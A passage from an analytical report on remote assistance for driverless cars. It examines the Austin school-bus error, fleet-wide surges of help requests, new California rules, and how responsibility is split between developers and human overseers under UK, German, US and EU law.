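| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. It treats the differences in delay between companies as a serious risk, which is more convincing for remote driving than for remote assistance. When a stopped car requests help, the assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and decide, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay from Manila makes little difference. The total time from request to response matters more, including any wait for an available assistant, because a gap in traffic may have closed by then.

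Delay matters most at Tesla, the only company that told Markey its staff may drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph. The low limit makes sense because it keeps the extra stopping distance short. But Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case delay, so outsiders cannot judge whether the limit is low enough.

Waymo was the only company with remote assistants abroad, who make up half of its assistance staff and need a local licence but not an American one. The other companies all require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few assistants who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's concern about road knowledge is reasonable, but a licence is a weak test of that knowledge. A company could instead test every assistant on the rules of the places they serve, which would also help an assistant in Michigan who answers questions about Texas.

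All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Several also said that cars are often designed to stop safely, typically by pulling over, if they lose contact with their assistant. Pulling over is a good fallback on an open road, but the situation that made the car ask for help may also prevent it from pulling over without help.

### The Austin case of 12 January 2026

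One case in Austin, Texas, shows how wrong advice can get through. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it partly from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended.

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
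2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car drove past the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still extended, and the car behind followed.

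Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally that morning, and people were driving five of them. The sixth, a Waymo car, had acted correctly until a person misdirected it.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The NTSB's account makes both explanations less likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus stood still with its signals on throughout. The assistant may have misread the images, or the cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive. The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's answer.

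The case also shows a weakness in the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something its software has detected with confidence, such as a pedestrian in its path. But this safeguard is weakest for the most important questions, because a car usually requests help when its software has low confidence, and then it has little basis for rejecting the reply.

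For a few questions, developers could make it harder for the car to act on a wrong answer. A car that has stopped for a possible school bus could wait until a second assistant agrees that it may go, or until the bus moves off. This would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus with its signals off, but that delay is acceptable when the car might otherwise drive past children. Developers that train on assistants' answers should also check them against the video afterwards. Otherwise, the reply in Austin would train the car to ignore flashing lights and extended stop arms.

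The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary, and no final report seems to have followed by November. The board has since begun investigating another case, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA opened a separate recall query in November, after the school-bus recall.

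Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, asks when a company should stop operating because it knows that its cars are breaking the law. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that Waymo, which refused to pause its Austin service during school-bus hours, could also have put safety drivers in the cars. They would have had a direct view of the stop arms and needed to stay alert for only a few hours a day.

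### When many cars ask at once

Waymo's figures amount to about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Whether that is enough assistants depends on how often the cars request help, which the companies would not disclose.

An invented example shows how quickly the answer can change. Suppose each of 43 cars makes one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The share of the assistant's time that this takes up is

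$$\frac{43 \times 30}{3600} \approx 0.36$$

or 36 per cent. With three requests an hour, the figure is 108 per cent, so the assistant can never catch up. Sharing the work between 70 assistants does not solve this. The 3,000 cars would make 9,000 requests an hour and the assistants could answer 8,400. After an hour, 600 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach the front of the queue.

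Even the lighter workload can overwhelm the assistants if the requests arrive together. At one request per car per hour, the assistants are idle for most of the hour on average, but if all 3,000 cars made their requests at once, clearing the queue would take about 21 minutes. The risk is greater when the whole fleet runs the same policy, because a situation that confuses one car will probably confuse the others too.

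On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Lung and Carlson in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026), Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because they could not handle the dark signals. The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take the cars off the streets.

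The published figures do not show how many of the stopped cars had asked for assistance, so the example is not a reconstruction of what happened. The long hold was also on a dispatcher's phone call, not a request from a car. But the pattern fits a sudden surge better than a permanent staff shortage, because the same arrangement had worked on ordinary days.

Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Reducing the number of requests would be better, and Waymo has since updated its software to interpret dark traffic signals better. That helps with the next power failure, but an earthquake or a flood could cause every car to request help at once, each with a different problem. Companies therefore also need a way to take many cars off the road quickly without answering each request individually.

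### Rules for remote assistance

No federal standard in the United States governs remote assistance, according to Markey's office, which wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. The NTSB intends to issue recommendations from its Austin investigation. It cannot enforce them, but Lung and Carlson note that transport companies typically adopt them. Germany has created a legal role for remote oversight, called the technical supervisor.

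California has the most detailed American rules described here. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, and they treat remote assistants and remote drivers separately:

- Both need a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign ones, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines.
- Both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services.
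- Assistants need training and certification for their work.
- Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, although taxi drivers do.
- Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, with staff who know the situation of the vehicle.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute hold, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for an assistant. A company could meet the rule by moving staff from assisting cars to answering calls.

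The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* also requires a company to describe its remote assistance in its safety case before it can test or operate vehicles without a driver. The description must cover what triggers a request, how long responses take, what data the assistant receives and how the company trains its staff. It must also give the average and maximum latency and explain how the company tested the system with those delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey neither figure, but they would have to give both to the DMV if they applied for a driverless permit. The rule does not by itself make the figures public.

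Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, proposes three further measures in his essay *Backroom Drivers*: adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*). He wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm but to let companies decide how to manage them.

An adversarial audit might send assistants misleading scenes mixed in with real requests, such as a school bus whose stop arm is partly hidden, and count the wrong answers. An emergency simulation might turn off every traffic light in a model of San Francisco and measure how long the cars wait. Emergency geofencing means ordering vehicles to leave or avoid an area, which California already allows emergency officials to do by messaging the company.

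Of the three, the simulation would do the most to prevent another blackout, because it tests the whole system when every car needs help at once. Average response times from ordinary days don't measure that. The audit would better protect against another wrong answer like the one in Austin. Both could work without the regulator setting a staffing ratio or a maximum delay.

The industry has a reasonable case for that flexibility. After companies told the California DMV that its draft requirements for remote staff did not match industry standards, the department changed its definitions to follow SAE International's. It also accepted that automated driving has no single safety standard, so it asks companies to explain which methods they used. A fixed ratio of cars to assistants would be a poor rule, since a car that needs help once a week requires far less support than one that needs it every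 hour. Markey's office accepts that a car with a person behind the wheel needs less rigorous remote assistance than a driverless one.

If companies choose their own staffing and delays, they should still disclose how often cars request help, how long responses take and how often assistants are wrong, because regulators need this information. Publishing these figures per million miles would reveal little about how the software works.

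California's new reports will not supply all of this. The state no longer collects disengagement reports, which covered takeovers during testing. Companies had called for a narrower measure to avoid the burden of reporting routine events, and the California DMV concluded that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers that test drivers make because the system has failed, hard braking during tests, and vehicle immobilisations.

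A precautionary takeover no longer counts, although developers may use such takeovers for training. An immobilisation counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives an answer and drives on would not qualify. A case like Austin's would not qualify either, since nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense, the car did not get stuck and there was no collision. Police in California can now issue a notice to the manufacturer for such a violation, but only if an officer sees it.

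The rules give the DMV more ways to respond. Before April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did. It can now limit the size of a fleet, its hours or the roads it uses, or require a person in the vehicle. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after several had entered or approached active work zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This brings back the safety operator and the problem of keeping that person alert.

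## Dividing responsibility between developers and human overseers

A specialist behind the wheel can prevent a crash, but may also be blamed for one caused mostly by the software. Judging whether that is fair requires distinguishing four kinds of responsibility that people often confuse.

Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. If a crash would not have happened without both a supervisor's late braking and a developer's faulty software, both caused it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and blame usually requires some control over events and some way of knowing about the danger. For criminal responsibility, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person or company committed an offence. Civil responsibility determines who pays compensation. A claimant normally has to show only that their account is more likely than not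 to be true, and some rules make a company pay even if it took all reasonable care.

Causal, moral, criminal and financial responsibility for a crash can fall on different parties. If a safety operator faints without warning and the car hits a cyclist, the operator is part of the cause but deserves no blame and has probably committed no crime. The company that runs the car may still have to pay compensation.

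### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the phrase a philosophical definition and began to apply it to self-driving cars. The paper builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for actions that come from their own decision-making, if that decision-making responds to reasons. It extends this idea to systems of people and machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

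The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. For example, a car tracks the reason for slowing near schools if it slows near a school it has never seen, rather than only at the junctions where its recorded drivers slowed.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

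Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person at the wheel, so a driverless taxi could satisfy both with nobody aboard. A customer who watches the road but does not know which hazards the car cannot detect does not satisfy the tracing condition, though someone at the developer might. A driving policy that copies a driver's needless braking fails the tracking condition because it follows the driver's movements but not the reasons behind them.

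One objection is that people's reasons conflict. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants more room and the regulator wants the car to obey the law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, distinguish reasons close to the action, such as an intention to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely. The distinction helps when a driver's sudden movement contradicts the driver's own plan, but it does not settle whose reasons should take priority when the passenger and the cyclist disagree.

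The tracing condition has a different problem, which is how much understanding it should require. Perhaps nobody understands a large neural network well enough to predict what it will do at an unfamiliar junction, in which case requiring that much understanding would rule out every policy of this kind. But if a general grasp of the test results is enough, a company could satisfy the condition by appointing an executive to read them. The condition is more useful as a requirement that developers find out what their policies do than as a pass-or-fail test for cars.

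### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator who had little control over a system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation whether or not anyone intended this. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish draws the idea from earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had mostly been monitoring it, suddenly had to fly by hand. All 228 people aboard died. Elish argues that public accounts of such accidents emphasise the operators' errors and neglect the design that made those errors likely.

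In an experiment reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for hypothetical pedestrian deaths. When only the human or only the machine had erred, participants put more blame on whichever had made the error. When both had erred, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

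The main objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest human is sometimes badly at fault. Her term describes misplaced blame, so applying it requires a separate judgment about how much blame the person deserves. An operator who ignored the road for five seconds deserves more blame than one who had half a second to react. Case studies of accidents where the blame looks misplaced also cannot show how common misplaced blame is. And if companies and courts excused every overseer, overseers would have less reason to pay attention.

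The idea is still a useful check on how a company describes an accident. If the school bus error in Austin had injured a child, the company could easily have blamed only the assistant who answered "No" and ignored how the question reached that person.

### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe is a clear test of Elish's idea. The operator's inattention was one cause, but the NTSB found several others in Uber's design. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was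 driving.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

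This resembles a moral crumple zone, because the only person convicted was the operator, while her employer had chosen the software, the braking delay and the number of operators. But Vasquez did have some control. Her job was to watch the road, and she was looking down for most of the time when she could have seen Herzberg.

Her conviction may therefore have been fair even though the overall result was not. Criminal law is easier to apply to one person's lapse than to a series of engineering and management decisions, each of which may look defensible by itself. A civil claim is a better way to examine those decisions, but because of the settlement, no court did.

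### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury examined a manufacturer's design in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

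In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so Tesla owes about $243 million. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant.

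The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out in support of Tesla's appeal:

- geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Judge Beth Bloom let that claim go to trial partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also noted McGee's testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

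Tesla argues in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla adds that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those circumstances.

That is a strong answer to the claim about braking, but a weaker one to the claims about the other two features, which would have worked before the emergency began. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might not have felt able to search for his phone. But he might have searched for it anyway, as many drivers do in ordinary cars, and this uncertainty is a reason to give him the larger share of responsibility.

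The split would have mattered even more if McGee had sued. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver found 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, so the verdict helps bystanders more than it helps the customers who supervise the system.

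Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. Tesla wants the punitive award removed entirely. It cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court disallowed punitive damages against it on what Tesla considers a nearly identical record.

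The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling appears to have followed, so the verdict stands but is not final.

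The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that manufacturers will abandon safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. The Chamber's concern is reasonable for braking technology that no manufacturer had yet perfected. It is less persuasive for geofencing, because a company can limit where its product operates without inventing a better sensor.

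### British, German, American and EU law

Traffic law used to assume that every vehicle had a human driver, and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries have signed, required one. *Examination of Ethical Issues Regarding Intelligent Cars* (Stefán, 2022) describes an amendment, in force since July 2022, that lets an automated driving system satisfy this requirement if it complies with national technical and traffic law. Each country must then decide who takes over the driver's legal duties.

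#### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives most of those duties to a company. Each authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, often the manufacturer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can penalise the entity if the vehicle breaks traffic law. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the authorisation must also state whether a feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. If the feature does not need one, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

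A user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence for how the vehicle drives itself. This immunity covers signals and lighting, for example, but not the person's own condition, such as being drunk. It generally ends if the vehicle prompts the person to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed.

Section 47 also protects people against abrupt handovers. If an offence results from what the vehicle did before the person took control, the person remains immune unless their driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This guards against the moral crumple zone, because returning control a second before a crash does not by itself shift the blame to the person.

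The protection does not cover driver assistance. Under the Act, a vehicle drives autonomously only if nobody has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately, so a customer who supervises a Level 2 car is still the driver.

Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 made insurers responsible for compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Much of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still awaits detailed regulations, and the government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare.

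#### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, divides the duties for driverless vehicles among three parties. The manufacturer must assess the risks, secure the vehicle against attack and train the people who will operate it. The keeper, usually the owner or fleet company, must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone supervises it. The technical supervisor, a person who can work remotely, approves manoeuvres when the vehicle cannot continue by itself and can switch the system off. The vehicle must reject a prescribed manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

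The keeper generally has to compensate victims even if no one was careless, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries from automated driving. The keeper must also have insurance that covers the technical supervisor. A victim who sues the supervisor personally would normally have to prove that the supervisor was at fault.

#### The United States

In the United States, state law governs most of these claims. To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence at work, so a company cannot avoid a claim by blaming its safety operator.

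Product liability concerns the vehicle itself. Florida uses two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Jurors must judge the design by the technology available when the company made the product.

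#### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if a software update under its control caused the defect. The directive's introductory text treats a product substantially changed by an update as newly put on the market, so a car sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after such an update in 2027.

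The result in *Benavides* would also have been different under the directive, which does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a third party, such as a distracted driver, contributed to the harm. If a European court found the car defective, the manufacturer could owe a bystander full compensation and would have to seek a contribution from the driver.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI safety components in vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law, because Article 2 exempts them from nearly all of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

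The Act may still protect the people who supervise cars. AI that monitors and evaluates workers counts as high-risk, so software that scores a safety operator's attention could come under Article 14 even though the car does not. This is an inference from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which does not mention safety operators.

| Law | Who compensates the victim | Position of the human overseer |
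|---|---|---|
| UK | The insurer, which may recover from others | A user-in-charge is immune from most driving offences; a Level 2 driver is not |
| Germany | The keeper, without proof of fault | A technical supervisor is liable for their own fault |
| United States | Whoever was negligent or made a defective product | A driver can bear most of the fault; an employer usually pays for its employee |
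| EU directive | The manufacturer of a defective product | The overseer's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a bystander |

### Liability for whoever can best prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Agency theory, the economics of getting one party to act in another's interest, helps explain why this is hard. Di and colleagues describe the central problem as moral hazard. People who do not bear the full cost of their carelessness may take too little care, and others often cannot see how careful they were.

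Suppose a fault in a policy has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 million injury before the next release, an expected harm of $100,000. The developer could remove the fault by reviewing the training data for $40,000, while giving every supervisor enough extra training to prevent the harm would cost $200,000. The developer should do the review because it costs less than the expected harm and less than the extra training. If the developer has to pay for the whole injury, it will do the review to save money.

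The incentive disappears if the developer expects to pay less. If $c$ is the cost of the review, $p$ the probability of the injury, $H$ the harm and $q$ the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay, the review saves the developer money only when

$$c < q\,p\,H$$

If victims can prove the link to the training data only one time in four, then $q$ is 0.25 and the developer expects to pay $25,000, so skipping the review is cheaper. A one-third share of the fault, as in *Benavides*, has nearly the same effect, because the developer expects to pay $33,000. Punitive damages can restore the incentive to do the review. Tesla's total of $243 million is almost twice the full compensation for the crash, although jurors award punitive damages to punish misconduct, not to correct developers' incentives.

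Di and colleagues compare strict liability, which makes a party pay for all the damage it causes, with fault-based liability, which applies only if the party also fell below a standard of care. Strict liability suits training data better, because courts have no settled standard for how carefully a company should filter the takeovers it uses for training. But it may raise prices or delay vehicles that would save lives. Di and colleagues also describe an alternative from Guerra and colleagues, in which the manufacturer pays whenever everyone else involved took due care.

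Even under this argument, supervisors should bear some of the responsibility. A supervisor can put down a phone with little effort, and nobody else can prevent that distraction as easily. Responsibility should follow the task, so supervisors should answer for watching the road and developers for how they use what supervisors do.

### A bad correction that a later version repeats

These two tasks overlap when a supervisor's mistake becomes training data. Suppose a safety operator is testing a car, and it starts to brake for a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. The operator sees nobody, assumes the car is braking for no reason and presses the accelerator. The pedestrian steps back, and nobody is hurt.

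The developer's software records the event as a correction of needless braking, and the clip goes into the training set. In September, in a different city, a driverless taxi running the new version fails to brake for another half-hidden pedestrian and breaks her leg.

Stefán argues that involving people in training can make a vehicle more ethical because it learns good practices from them. It can also learn bad practices from them. The operator in this example contributed to the September injury but deserves little blame for it, because she could not know how the software would interpret one press of a pedal. The developer chose to treat the press as correct and was the only party able to check it against the sensor data before training.

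#### Who would answer

In the UK, the taxi's insurer would compensate the pedestrian and could try to recover the money from the developer. The regulator could penalise the authorised self-driving entity. If that entity had hidden a known fault from the regulator, it could also have committed a crime. The taxi's licensed operator would be responsible only for its own failures, such as ignoring an alert.

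In Germany, the keeper would pay first, without anyone having to prove fault, and could then claim against the manufacturer. The technical supervisor on duty in September would be liable only for their own mistakes during that trip.

An American claimant could sue the taxi company for negligence and the developer for a defective design. Under Florida's second test, she might argue that a reasonable alternative was to reject any correction that made the car accelerate towards a possible pedestrian. The developer could reply that such filters were not yet available when it trained the policy.

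Under the EU directive, the claimant would need to prove that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the developer was careless in choosing the clip. A car that does not brake for a visible pedestrian could well fail that test. The developer could not defend itself by blaming the fault on an update or on the operator's error.

The result would have been harsher if the September car had been a Level 2 car with a customer at the wheel. All of these countries would have considered her the driver, and she would have had perhaps a second to correct a mistake the car had learned from a stranger. Even if she had been watching the road, a jury might well have given her most of the fault, as the jury in *Benavides* did with McGee. She would fit the term "moral crumple zone" more strictly than Vasquez did in the Tempe case, because she would have had far less chance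 to prevent the injury.

#### What records would prove it

The claimant can win under strict liability without knowing about the March clip. Proof of where the fault came from matters more when the insurer, the keeper and the developer argue about who finally pays, or when a prosecutor considers charges.

| What someone has to prove | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Who controlled the car in March, and what they did | Pedal, steering and sensor logs from before and after the takeover |
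| Why the operator intervened | The reason she gave, and any reviewer's decision |
| That the clip entered training | A list of the data used for each version |
| That the clip changed the driving | The saved starting model and training settings, so that an expert can retrain without the clip |
| That the developer could have found the fault | Test results and earlier fault reports |
| Which version drove the taxi | The vehicle's own data recorder |

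German law covers part of this list. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data, including the commands sent to the vehicle and the state of its software, when the technical supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near-accidents. These records would help with the September trip but would not show what went into the training set.

Retraining would provide the best evidence of causation. An expert could train several versions with the March clip and several without it, then run all of them through a simulation of the September crash. Suppose the versions with the clip fail in 12 per cent of runs and the others in 3 per cent. If the clip never prevents a failure, the share of failures that it explains is

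$$\frac{0.12 - 0.03}{0.12} = 0.75$$

A 75 per cent probability could satisfy a civil court that the clip more likely than not caused the crash, provided the court trusted the simulation. That probability would fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

In practice, the training set might contain 200 similar mistaken corrections from different people. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, but removing all of them would fix the fault. The developer's decision to accept them all would therefore have made a provable difference, whereas no single person's correction would have. This is another reason to make the developer responsible for training data.

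Most of these records belong to the company with the strongest interest in the outcome. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' forensic expert in *Benavides* recovered crash data that Tesla had denied having. Tesla denies a cover-up and points out that the judge found no bad faith. The EU directive addresses this problem by letting courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

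#### The person who gave the feedback

None of the British, German or EU laws described here has a specific rule for someone whose feedback trained a system. They regulate people as drivers, users, keepers or supervisors, and those roles end with the trip. General law still applies, so the operator could face a charge of careless driving for what she did in March, and someone who deliberately added dangerous corrections to a training set could face much more serious charges.

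A paid operator has some protection as an employee. Her employer would normally pay injured third parties, and German labour law limits what an employer can recover from a worker for an honest mistake. A rater who works as a contractor may not have that protection. The EU directive is unlikely to cover raters, because it applies to businesses that make or supply products and does not treat information by itself as a product.

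Contracts could fill the gap, but agreements with raters and safety operators are rarely public, so it is unclear how many address harm caused by later versions. A contract could also make matters worse, for example if a developer asks customers to guarantee that their corrections are safe. Customers cannot guarantee this, because they do not know how the developer will use their corrections or which other recordings it will combine them with.

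Holding people who give feedback liable for later crashes would make their feedback less reliable. Operators who feared blame would take over at the slightest doubt, and the policy would learn to drive too cautiously. If their employer instead rewarded them for few takeovers, they would intervene too late. Developers should promise in writing that people who give honest feedback will not be held liable for what a later version does. Operators should still answer for their own careless interventions, such as pressing the accelerator without checking behind a van.
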